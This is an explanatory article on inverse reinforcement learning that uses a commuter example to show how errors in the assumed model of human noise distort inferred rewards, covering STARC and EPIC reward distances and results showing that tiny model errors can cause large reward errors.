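# How errors in the assumed model of human noise affect rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning

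## What does a reward learner assume about human error?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goal, written as a rule for scoring each step, from the agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rule and searches for behaviour that scores well. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices too, but mostly from single choices. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with long chains of choices, in which an early step may make sense only because of where it leads. Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave it its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

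People use inverse reinforcement learning for two purposes. One is to copy behavior. An engineer who wants a car to imitate a skilled driver needs a reward that leads to good driving, even if the driver doesn't have that reward in mind. The other is to learn what people value, which requires the inferred reward to match the one they actually have. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) focuses mainly on the second purpose, where a wrong reward does the most damage.

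### A commuter and two trains

A choice between train routes, which Skalse and Abate mention in passing, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The numbers here are invented. A commuter can take a direct train to the office or a usually quicker route that changes at a junction. On the second route, the first train runs late one time in five and the commuter misses the connection.

| State | Action | What follows | Reward |
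|---|---|---|---|
| Home station | Direct train | Office | −4 |
| Home station | Connecting train | Junction in time (80%) or junction late (20%) | −1 |
| Junction, in time | Board the onward train | Office | −1 |
| Junction, late | Wait, then board | Office | −6 |

The commuter's possible situations are states, and the choices are actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, such as the 80% and 20% above. The reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step from state s to next state s′ by action a. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as the same reward now. Together, these parts make up a Markov decision process. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

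One more quantity does most of the work later on. Q∗(s, a) is the total discounted reward the commuter can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. For the direct train it is −4. For the connecting train it is

−1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × −6) = −2.8,

so the connection is the better choice by 1.2 points. Expected total reward also ranks whole policies from best to worst, and that ranking is the policy ordering.

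A reward learner doesn't see the reward column. It has the timetable and a record of the commuter's mornings, 77 in every hundred by the connecting train and 23 by the direct one, and must infer the rewards. The record alone can't determine them. The commuter could prefer the connection and slip now and then, like both routes equally and pick on a whim, or prefer the direct train but misread the timetable most mornings. To infer a reward from the record, the learner needs a human model (many papers call it a behavioural model), which is an assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. The noise model is the part of this assumption about how often, and in which direction, people depart from the best action.

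### Three standard models of the person

Nearly all algorithms in the field use one of three models of human behavior. The oldest is optimality, which Ng and Russell used. It assumes that a person takes an action only if no other action in that state has a higher Q∗. This model is simple but brittle. If a commuter sometimes takes each of two different trains, the model implies that she values them equally, so a single absent-minded choice can make a clear preference look like indifference.

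Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q∗(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person in that state. The parameter β is the noise level, and it runs the opposite way from what its name suggests. At β = 0 the commuter tosses a coin. At β = 1 the gap of 1.2 points gives the connecting train 77% of mornings, and at β = 5 it gives 99.8%. Some papers call β a temperature, though Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the more accurate name, inverse temperature.

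This model makes a strong assumption about which mistakes people make, as well as how often they make them. It assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the value lost increases, and that nothing about an option except its value affects how often people choose it. Two actions of equal value are therefore equally likely, even if one is familiar and the other is listed at the bottom of a timetable.

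The remaining model is maximal causal entropy. Here the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ].

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy π spreads its probability over the actions, and α sets the size of the bonus. The word "causal" means that each choice depends only on what has happened so far, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains, and never on how the future turns out. The policy that maximises this sum looks much like the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value in place of Q∗:

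Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / α) ].

The Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models differ in how the person looks ahead. Q∗ assumes perfect choices from the next step on, so a Boltzmann commuter makes errors now but plans as if they will never make another. The soft value used in maximal causal entropy takes the randomness of later choices into account. Suppose two equally good onward trains leave the junction instead of one. Q∗ stays the same and the Boltzmann model still predicts 77%. Under maximal causal entropy with α = 1, the extra option adds log 2 to the value of reaching the junction, and the prediction rises to about 86%. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough model of limited ability, since people who know they make mistakes may well avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. The added value does make the model favour routes on which several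 actions are good enough.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. The practical reason they give is that it assigns some probability to every possible sequence of actions, so the learner can attribute an imperfect demonstration to random error. This model of the expert is still a normal starting point. For example, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes it throughout its main analysis, then relaxes it for experts who are slightly mistaken about the goal or noisier than the learner supposes.

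### From choices to a reward

Given a human model, the most direct method is maximum likelihood: choose the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. For the commuter, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 turns 77 mornings against 23 into the correct value gap of log(77/23), or about 1.2. Larger problems need some structure, so the learner usually treats reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of waiting or number of changes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) showed in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that the direction in which to adjust the weights is the feature totals in the real behaviour minus the totals the model expects under the current weights. If the commuter waits on platforms less than the model predicts, the penalty for waiting should go up. The problem is convex, so following this rule can't get stuck short of the best-fitting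 weights.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep a whole distribution over reward functions. They start with a prior, which says how plausible each reward function is before any data, and multiply it by the Boltzmann probability of each observed choice:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choice 1 | R) × P(choice 2 | R) × …

The posterior puts more weight on rewards that explain the behaviour well. It also shows how unsure the learner should be, although Gleave and Toyer note that the method is hard to scale beyond small problems. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that the person's policy doesn't change over time.

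Both methods use the human model to calculate the probability of each choice given a reward. A Bayesian learner therefore has no particular protection against a false human model, because its posterior describes uncertainty about the reward assuming that the human model is true.

### Scarce data, ambiguous rewards and a false model

An inferred reward can be wrong because the learner has seen too little behavior. A commuter who takes the connecting train with probability 0.77 has about a 27% chance of taking it on all five days of a working week. Maximum likelihood would then estimate an infinite gap in value between taking the train and not taking it. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual argument for a Bayesian treatment, that a posterior captures this sort of uncertainty, which a single best estimate hides. The error shrinks as the learner observes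 more mornings.

Partial identifiability means that several reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited data and a correct human model can't separate them. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which an agent keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to one of the other three. High reward in any one of those three would explain this behaviour. Skalse and colleagues worked out how far this ambiguity extends for each standard model, and two of the transformations they describe recur in the theory.

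Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Pick a number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If both junction states have a potential of 2 and the other states have 0, the first leg of the connecting route earns −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and the onward legs earn −3 and −8 instead of −1 and −6. The commuter gains 1.8 on reaching the junction and loses 2 on leaving, which is discounted to 1.8, so the whole route is still worth −2.8. The potential has to be zero at the office because the journey ends there, and a bonus for arriving would never be subtracted. With these rewards, the gain and loss cancel only if the discount rate γ is 0.9.

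S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average fixed. The first leg of the connecting route earns −1 whether or not it arrives in time. If it instead earned −0.5 for arriving in time and −3 for arriving late, the average would still be 0.8 × −0.5 + 0.2 × −3 = −1, so values and choices would not change. The average stays at −1 only for these transition probabilities. If the train ran late half the time, it would be −1.75.

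This ambiguity is mostly harmless as long as the machine stays in the environment where it learnt the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. They also show that the orderings are no longer guaranteed to match when the machine uses the reward in a new environment.

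A learner's human model is misspecified when it differs from the process that really produced the behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes this with two functions. The real process, g, turns the person's true reward R∗ into a policy g(R∗), and f is the learner's human model. With enough data, the learner settles on a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R∗). If f and g differ, R_H may or may not resemble R∗.

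Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that the connection fails half the time, and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The connecting route then looks worth −4.15 to them, a little worse than the direct train, so they take it on only 46% of mornings. The learner assumes that the commuter knows the true odds. If it already has the other rewards right, it can fit the record only by changing the penalty for a missed connection from the true −6 to −13.5. Another thousand mornings of data would make it more certain of −13.5. The error doesn't come from ambiguity between equivalent rewards, because −13.5 ranks the direct train first, while the true reward ranks the connecting route first.

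### Why the standard models are false of people

Nobody in the field believes that people are Boltzmann-rational. The standard models discount the future at a constant rate, but a large body of behavioural research finds that people weigh the near future much more heavily than a constant rate allows. The models also assume that people are neutral about risk, which they often aren't. People also act on false beliefs and overlook available options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that even work that tries to model human error more faithfully holds the person's policy fixed over time, although people learn. Many of these errors are systematic, so a learner that expects only random errors is liable to mistake them for preferences.

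There is some direct evidence that human behaviour differs from simulated behaviour. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations. On two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they compared human demonstrations with ones from a trained agent. The best design choices depended on which kind of demonstration was used. Showing the algorithm the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting states helped on most tasks with machine demonstrations. With human demonstrations, it hurt, and a different formula for the imitation reward performed best. The researchers point out that people sometimes sit idle while they think about the next move. Idling is by far the most probable action in those moments, so under a Boltzmann model it would have to be what the person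 values most.

Skalse and Abate cite this study as showing that human data differ from data generated under the standard assumptions, which slightly overstates its findings. The machine demonstrations came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, not from a Boltzmann model with a known β. The human demonstrators could also decide when to stop, while the imitating agent always had to run for exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks. Still, the human demonstrators did pause, and none of the three standard models accounts for time spent thinking.

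Better psychology would make the human model less wrong, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever make it right, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer most of the main questions of cognitive science. Some misspecification will therefore remain, so it matters how much error inference can tolerate. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a summary for general readers, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask whether accurate inferences require a highly accurate human model or only a roughly accurate one. If rough accuracy is enough, researchers can improve their models step by step and expect the inferred rewards to improve too. But if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward, a machine with a nearly correct human model could still be wrong about what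 people want.

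## How does a wrong noise model distort the inferred reward?

How much damage a wrong human model does depends on how the learner turns behaviour into numbers. The easiest case to work through is a single choice from a menu, with nothing to plan for afterwards. Each option x has a list of features f(x), its reward is the weighted sum θ·f(x), and the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(x) = exp(β θ·f(x)) / Z(θ),

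where Z(θ) adds up the exponentials over the whole menu. The learner fits the weights θ by maximum likelihood.

### What the fitted model has to reproduce

The average log-probability of the observed choices is

L(θ) = β θ·μ − log Z(θ),

where μ is the average feature list of the options the person actually chose. The slope of log Z(θ) is β times the average features that the model predicts, E_θ[f]. So the slope of L is β(μ − E_θ[f]), which is Ziebart and colleagues' rule for adjusting the weights, and it reaches zero only where

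E_θ[f] = μ.

The best-fitting weights are therefore those under which a Boltzmann chooser would have the same average features as the real person. Suppose a commuter's chosen routes average six minutes of waiting and 0.4 changes. The learner will find weights that give its modeled commuter the same averages, whatever led the real commuter to those routes, because the data enter the formula only through μ.

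*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) starts from this same condition and derives the exponential formula by requiring the model to match the observed features and otherwise be as random as possible. The reward weights are then the multipliers that enforce the match. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the method this way. For sequences of choices, the condition also holds for the maximal causal entropy model, with feature totals along a path replacing the features of one option. The Boltzmann model needs a small change because Q∗ assumes perfect play from the next step on. With this model, the learner matches the features that a perfect player would go on to collect after each observed action.

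Gleave and Toyer point out that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy that matches the person's feature totals earns the same true reward as the person. *MEReQ* (2024) also notes that this holds whatever the person's weights are. A learner with a false human model can therefore imitate someone well and still be wrong about what they want, because the model's error distorts the inferred weights.

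To see how large that error is, suppose the person's real choice process shifts the average features by δμ from what a Boltzmann chooser with the true weights would produce. Changing the weights by a small δθ moves the model's predicted averages by about β Cov(f) δθ, where Cov(f) is the covariance matrix of the features under the model's choice probabilities. The learner has to absorb the whole shift by changing the weights, so

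δθ ≈ Cov(f)⁻¹ δμ / β.

A small covariance makes for a large error.

### Near-certain choices amplify errors

The covariance is small when the person nearly always does the same thing. With two options and one feature that marks the better of them, the average feature is just the probability p of choosing the better option, and the covariance is p(1 − p). Take β = 1 and let the learner misread p by half a percentage point. If the person chooses evenly, reading 50% as 50.5% moves the inferred gap in value by 0.02. At the earlier commuter's 77%, the same mistake moves it by 0.03. At 98.5%, reading 99% moves the gap from 4.18 to 4.60, about twenty times the error at even odds. (The formula above predicts 0.34 instead of 0.41, because the covariance keeps shrinking as p rises.)

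Consistent choices are good evidence about which option a person prefers, but less reliable evidence about how strongly they prefer it. If someone picks the same option 985 times in a thousand, the estimate of how strongly they prefer it depends on the other fifteen choices, and slips and distractions can easily account for five of those.

The error also spreads to comparisons that the learner never observed. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. In their example, the data show people preferring option i to option k 99% of the time and k to j only 2% of the time, but include no comparison of i with j. Two models fitted to these data give 99.99% and 98.01% for the first comparison, a small difference. Yet the first model predicts that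 people prefer i to j 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% instead of 99.5%, but its own equation gives 99.5%.) The reward difference between i and j is the sum of two large differences with opposite signs, so a modest error in either one can be larger than the sum.

Replacing the exponential with some other curve wouldn't help much. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same sensitivity appears in any model where the probability of preferring one option rises smoothly and symmetrically from 0 to 1 with the difference in scores. Such a curve flattens near 0 and 1, so when a reward learner works back from probabilities to scores, a small change in a probability near either end produces a large change in the inferred score difference. They conclude that a modeller must either represent near-certain preferences and accept this sensitivity, or shrink those preferences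 towards even odds and lose some accuracy. Their analysis assumes that preferences are transitive, but human preferences sometimes aren't.

### Three options and an occasional lapse

Suppose a person chooses among options A, B and C, worth 4, 2.2 and 0. Nine times in ten they choose as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 would, and the rest of the time they aren't paying attention and pick at random. The learner correctly assumes that β = 1, but its noise model leaves out the lapses.

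| Option | True value | Share without lapses | Share with lapses | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 84.5% | 79.4% | 2.82 |
| B | 2.2 | 14.0% | 15.9% | 1.21 |
| C | 0 | 1.5% | 4.7% | 0 |

Choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so the learner can fix C's value at 0. The inferred values for A and B are then the logarithms of the ratios of their shares to C's, log(79.4/4.7) and log(15.9/4.7). A Boltzmann chooser with these values would produce exactly the same shares.

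The lapses hardly change how often the person picks A or B, but they triple the share of C. The learner can explain so many choices of C only by moving C closer to the others. It gets the gap between A and B nearly right, at 1.61 instead of 1.8, while the gap between B and C falls from 2.2 to 1.21. (The covariance formula is no use for an error of this size. It predicts that the gap between A and C will shrink by 2.1, when it really shrinks by 1.18.)

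The error does harm because the gaps did not all shrink in proportion. B truly lies 55% of the way up from C to A, but the learner puts it at 43%. This reverses the ranking of B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. B is truly better, at 2.2 against an average of 2, but by the inferred values it is worse, at 1.21 against 1.41. The lapse rate here is 10%, but a rate a little over 3% would be enough to cause this reversal.

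A learner that knew the lapse rate could undo the lapses by subtracting 3.3 percentage points from each share and dividing by 0.9. It couldn't estimate that rate from these choices alone, because it would have three unknowns and this menu gives only two independent shares. Some human models do include lapses, such as the one in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which fits a rate of random choice together with the reward, the noise level and the discount rate. But extra noise parameters don't fix a model that has the wrong structure. In one simulated driving scenario from the same paper, no inferred reward adequately captured the behaviour of a driver with limited attention, even when all those parameters were free to vary.

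### How wrong is the inferred reward?

How far (2.82, 1.21, 0) is from (4, 2.2, 0) depends on how it is measured. One test is whether the two rewards have the same best policy. They do, since A has the highest reward in both, so a machine that only has to pick one of the three options will lose nothing from the difference between them.

This is a weak test. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much a reward function can change while its best policies stay the same. R₂ has the same best policies as R₁ whenever someone can assign each state s a number ψ(s) such that

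E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γ ψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were best under R₁. So the best actions must reach the mark and every other action must fall short of it, by any amount at all. In the example, B could be worth 3.9 or −50.

Policy ordering is a stricter test. When a person faces a single menu, a policy assigns a probability to each option, so "always B" and "A or C on a coin toss" are both policies. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the inferred reward fails the test. This matters because a machine acting in the world can seldom guarantee an outcome and must usually choose between gambles, such as the commuter's connecting train.

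Regret is the true value lost because of the mistake. A machine that takes the coin toss over B loses 0.2. The worst case is a gamble that gives A 43% of the time and C otherwise, which is exactly as good as B under the inferred reward. Its true value is 1.72, so taking it over B loses 0.48, or 12% of the difference in value between the best and worst policies.

The obvious measure of error is parameter distance, the straight-line distance between the inferred reward's list of parameters and the true reward's, which is 1.54 here. The table compares the inferred reward and four others with the true one. The last column uses a better measure, explained below.

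| Reward for A, B, C | Parameter distance | Same best policy | Same policy ordering | Worst-case regret | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred: 2.82, 1.21, 0 | 1.54 | Yes | No | 12% | 0.07 |
| Halved: 2, 1.1, 0 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Times 100: 400, 220, 0 | 452 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Plus 10: 14, 12.2, 10 | 17.3 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| B and C swapped: 4, 0, 2.2 | 3.11 | Yes | No | 80% | 0.55 |

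The inferred reward is the best of the five by parameter distance, although three of the others would never lead to a worse decision. A learner that assumed β = 1 for a person whose real β was 0.5 would infer the halved reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a wrong noise level by itself rescales the reward.

Parameter distance can also be small when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying the true reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives (0.04, 0.022, 0) and (−0.04, −0.022, 0), which are only 0.09 apart, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the general version of both problems in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. For any positive c, R and cR order policies the same way but can be any distance apart. For positive ε, εR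 and −εR order policies in opposite ways but can be arbitrarily close.

### Which changes preserve the ordering

The distance between two rewards should be zero if they rank every policy the same way. By the theorem of Skalse and Abate mentioned earlier, this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

A policy's expected total reward depends on how often it takes each possible step from state to state, with later steps discounted. It is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the reward for that step. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of all such counts, across policies, as a solid shape with flat faces in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, for |S| states and |A| actions. Expected reward is a linear function on this shape. If two linear functions rank every point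 of a solid shape the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, any remaining difference between them lies in directions that change no policy's rank, and potential shaping and S′-redistribution account for all of these directions.

Suppose the person faces the same three-option menu repeatedly, so that there is only one state. Potential shaping then adds the same number to every option, and S′-redistribution changes nothing because each option has only one outcome. With A as the best option and C as the worst, the policy ordering depends only on where B lies between them. B is actually 55% of the way up from C to A, but the learner inferred 43%.

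### The STARC distance

STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of these distances, and Skalse and Abate use the following member of it for their results on misspecification:

1. Take every reward function that differs from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and pick the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. Call it c(R).
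2. Divide c(R) by its length, the square root of that sum, to get s(R). If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the results: d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

On the three-option menu, subtracting the average gives the smallest version of each reward. The true reward becomes (1.93, 0.13, −2.07), and dividing by its length gives (0.68, 0.05, −0.73). The inferred reward becomes (1.48, −0.13, −1.34), which the same division turns into (0.74, −0.07, −0.67). Half the distance between the two normalized rewards is 0.07. B is above the average of the three exactly when it beats an even chance of the other two, so the change in the sign of B's value is the reversal between B and the coin toss.

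The distance is 0 when the policy orderings are the same and 1 when they are opposite. In between, it is the sine of half the angle between the two standardised rewards, about 8 degrees here. By this formula, orthogonal rewards (those at right angles) are 0.71 apart, so Skalse and Abate speak loosely when they describe a distance near 0.5 as the mark of roughly orthogonal rewards. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or to comparing a reward with one that values all policies equally. Both are large errors, and several of the later theorems use 0.5 as their threshold.

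The STARC distance doesn't depend on how much is at stake. In the earlier example of the commuter who overestimated the chance of missing a connection, the learner inferred a penalty of −13.5 instead of −6. Under the inferred reward, the direct train comes out better by only 0.15 points, but the STARC distance is 1 because the commuter has only one real decision to make and the inferred reward reverses it.

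Finding the smallest equivalent reward is hard in large environments, so Skalse and colleagues offer another way to standardise rewards. They choose any fixed policy and replace the reward for each action with how much better or worse the action is than following that policy. If the fixed policy for the commuter is a coin toss, the connecting train gets +0.6 and the direct train gets −0.6. The potential shaping from the earlier example doesn't change these values because it cancels out.

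### Soundness and completeness

A distance between rewards is only useful if it tracks regret. Skalse and colleagues split this into two requirements. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward R₁, and J₂(π) for the same under R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

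The left side is the true reward lost by moving from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies. Soundness therefore means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to that gap. The guarantee covers every pair of policies, which helps because a real machine may improve its policy under R₂ without finding the best one.

A distance is complete if the reverse bound also holds, meaning there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, the loss for some pair of policies is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then implies a large worst-case regret, relative to the range of J₁. In the table of rewards above, the worst-case regret is about 1.7 times the STARC distance for the inferred reward and about 1.5 times for the swapped reward.

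All STARC distances are sound and complete. Soundness holds because two standardised rewards that are close give every policy nearly the same value. If those values differ by at most u, a policy that looks at least as good as another under one reward can be worse under the other by at most 2u. Scaling the true reward back to its original size then gives the regret bound. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances stay within fixed multiples of each other, which leaves little room for another distance to track worst-case regret better. However, the constants in these results depend on the environment, and the theorems don't guarantee that the one in the regret bound is small. A STARC distance of 0.07 can therefore correspond to different percentages of lost reward in different environments.

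The standard is also demanding because it is based on the worst case. In the example, that was a gamble with odds of exactly 43%, and a machine that never faces such a gamble will do better than the bound suggests. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that STARC distances are strict and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

### Why not EPIC?

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed an earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which became the most widely used. EPIC also removes potential shaping, then measures how closely the two standardised rewards correlate over all combinations of state, action and next state. It ignores the transition probabilities so that people can use it without knowing how the environment works.

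The drawback is that EPIC is not invariant to S′-redistribution. The first leg of the commuter's connecting route earns −1 whether or not the train is on time. Suppose it instead earned 99 for arriving in time and −401 for arriving late. With an 80% chance of being on time, the average would still be −1. The average is also −1 if the leg earns −101 for arriving in time and 399 for arriving late. These two alternative rewards rank the commuter's policies identically, but their numerical values are nearly opposite, and EPIC treats them as nearly opposite too. Skalse and Abate show that S′-redistribution can produce such pairs from any starting reward, with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

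That rules EPIC out for studying misspecification. The standard human models all predict the same behaviour for both rewards in such a pair, so a learner with a correct human model could infer the wrong one, and its error under EPIC would be almost maximal. Skalse and Abate calculate that no guarantee for these models could bound the EPIC distance below 0.5, which would make any such guarantee useless.

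EPIC has a regret bound, but Skalse and colleagues object that it scales with the size of the numbers in the reward function rather than with the gap between the best and worst policies. Under the reward containing 99 and −401, the commuter's decision is worth only 1.2 points, so a bound proportional to those large numbers could allow the machine to lose all 1.2.

In practice the difference is smaller than these examples suggest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions to test how well each distance predicted the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC distance, which rose to 0.87 with a different measure of length. The main objection to EPIC is therefore that theorems about misspecification require a distance that is never badly wrong.

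STARC distances can be inaccurate in large environments, where researchers can only estimate them from samples. Skalse and colleagues estimated a version of the distance that ranges from 0 to 2 on a simulated robot arm. A reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have scored 0 but scored 0.90, and the exact opposite of the true reward should have scored 2 but scored 1.71. They think sampling noise inflated the small distances, because the calculation adds up absolute differences and so the noise can't cancel out. The estimates still ranked the four test rewards correctly.

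## Can a tiny modelling error cause a huge reward error?

In the earlier example, leaving occasional lapses out of the noise model caused only a small reward error, but small modelling errors are not guaranteed to do so little harm. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a human model can have an arbitrarily small error and still lead to a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for every human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. Both proofs describe a possible person for whom inference fails, so the results matter more if real people could resemble such a person.

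### A person built around the data

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of parameters θ. The learner fits θ by maximum likelihood under its human model π̃, while the real person follows a different policy π\*. In each state, the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π\* ‖ π̃) = E[ log π\*(a | s; θ) − log π̃(a | s; θ) ],

where the average runs over the actions the real person would take. It is zero when the two policies agree. Hong and colleagues then take the largest value over all states and all θ, so a small result means that the model is nearly right in every situation, whatever the person wants.

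The theorem applies to environments with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any positive tolerance, there is a possible person whose divergence from the model is below the tolerance and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones. Yet the squared distance between that person's true reward parameters and the inferred ones is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of parameters.

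(That last figure is slightly too strong. If θ runs from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed a quarter. The proof does support an error of about half the largest distance, which is a quarter of the largest squared distance and still a large error.)

The inferred θ depends only on the observed actions and the learner's own model, so choosing the person's true reward afterwards doesn't change it. Hong and colleagues pick a true parameter θ\* far from the inferred θ. They then define a person who would behave exactly as the model predicts under any reward other than θ\*. Under θ\*, the person also follows the model, except in a narrow interval around each observed action, where the probability density jumps to the model's highest value. With a correct model of the person, θ\* is therefore the best explanation of the data. The learner's model omits these spikes,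 so its inferred θ stays the same.

The spikes barely affect the divergence because a high density on a very narrow interval adds up to very little probability. With n observed actions, making each interval's width proportional to the tolerance divided by n is enough.

### One action and a very narrow spike

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person chooses one number a between 0 and 1. The reward is a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), so a person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers and a person with θ near 1 prefers high ones. The learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. This is correct unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the probability density of the person's choices is a billion times higher than the learner assumes in a narrow interval around one number.

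Suppose that number is 0.99 and the learner sees the person choose it. (The paper uses exactly 1, but the reward there is 0 for every allowed θ, so choosing it wouldn't be evidence of a high θ.) Under the learner's model, 0.99 is about 2.7 times as likely for θ near 1 as for θ near 0, so the learner infers a θ near 1. To someone who knew about the spike, the same choice would be overwhelming evidence of a θ near 0. The rewards for θ near 0 and θ near 1 rank the numbers in opposite orders, so the large error in θ is also an error about what the person wants.

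For the divergence to stay below 0.001, the interval has to be narrower than about 10⁻¹³, and the person's choices would then fall inside it about once in 20,000. In a thousand choices, there is a 95% chance that none would. In that case the record would look like ordinary Boltzmann behaviour, and the learner would fit it almost as well as if its model were right.

Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice. It puts the person's biases at exactly the actions in the dataset. Although the probability density peaks at those actions, the person would hardly ever choose anything close to them. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible dataset, but not one that holds on average over the data a person would really produce. Hong and colleagues also prove a guarantee of the second kind under an extra assumption,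 which the person in this construction violates.

The example also needs extremely precise measurement. If the learner recorded the number to three decimal places, the spike would raise the probability of reading 0.990 by only about 9% for a person with θ near 0, so that reading would still favour θ near 1, even for someone who knew about the spike. With a short list of actions, such as two trains, no such spike is possible, because a model with a small divergence must give every action nearly the right probability.

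### The same problem in Bayesian statistics

The spike has a close precedent in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013). Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan proved there that, if the data are precise enough, arbitrarily small changes to the statistical model can move a Bayesian conclusion anywhere in the range that the prior allowed, however many data points there are. They measured the changes by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event, and by a related distance.

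The example from Owhadi and colleagues also uses numbers between 0 and 1 and a factor of a billion. Two models are almost identical, but for θ below 0.999 the second gives a billion times less density to a narrow gap around one half. The only data point is one half. With a uniform prior on θ, the estimated mean of the distribution is one half under the first model and close to 1 under the second. Hong and colleagues raise the density for the rewards they want to favour, and Owhadi and colleagues get the same effect on the inference by lowering it for everything else. A companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), remarks that the problem doesn't seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method, and Hong and colleagues find it in maximum likelihood too.

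It is natural to object that models like these look unrealistic and make the observed data absurdly improbable. Owhadi and colleagues answer with a milder case. They estimate the probability that an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, and the prior alone allows an estimate of at most one half. They then permit only models that give each data point a probability within a factor κ of some reference value, which excludes extreme gaps and spikes. With n very precise data points, the highest possible estimate is

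1 / (1 + κ^(−2n)).

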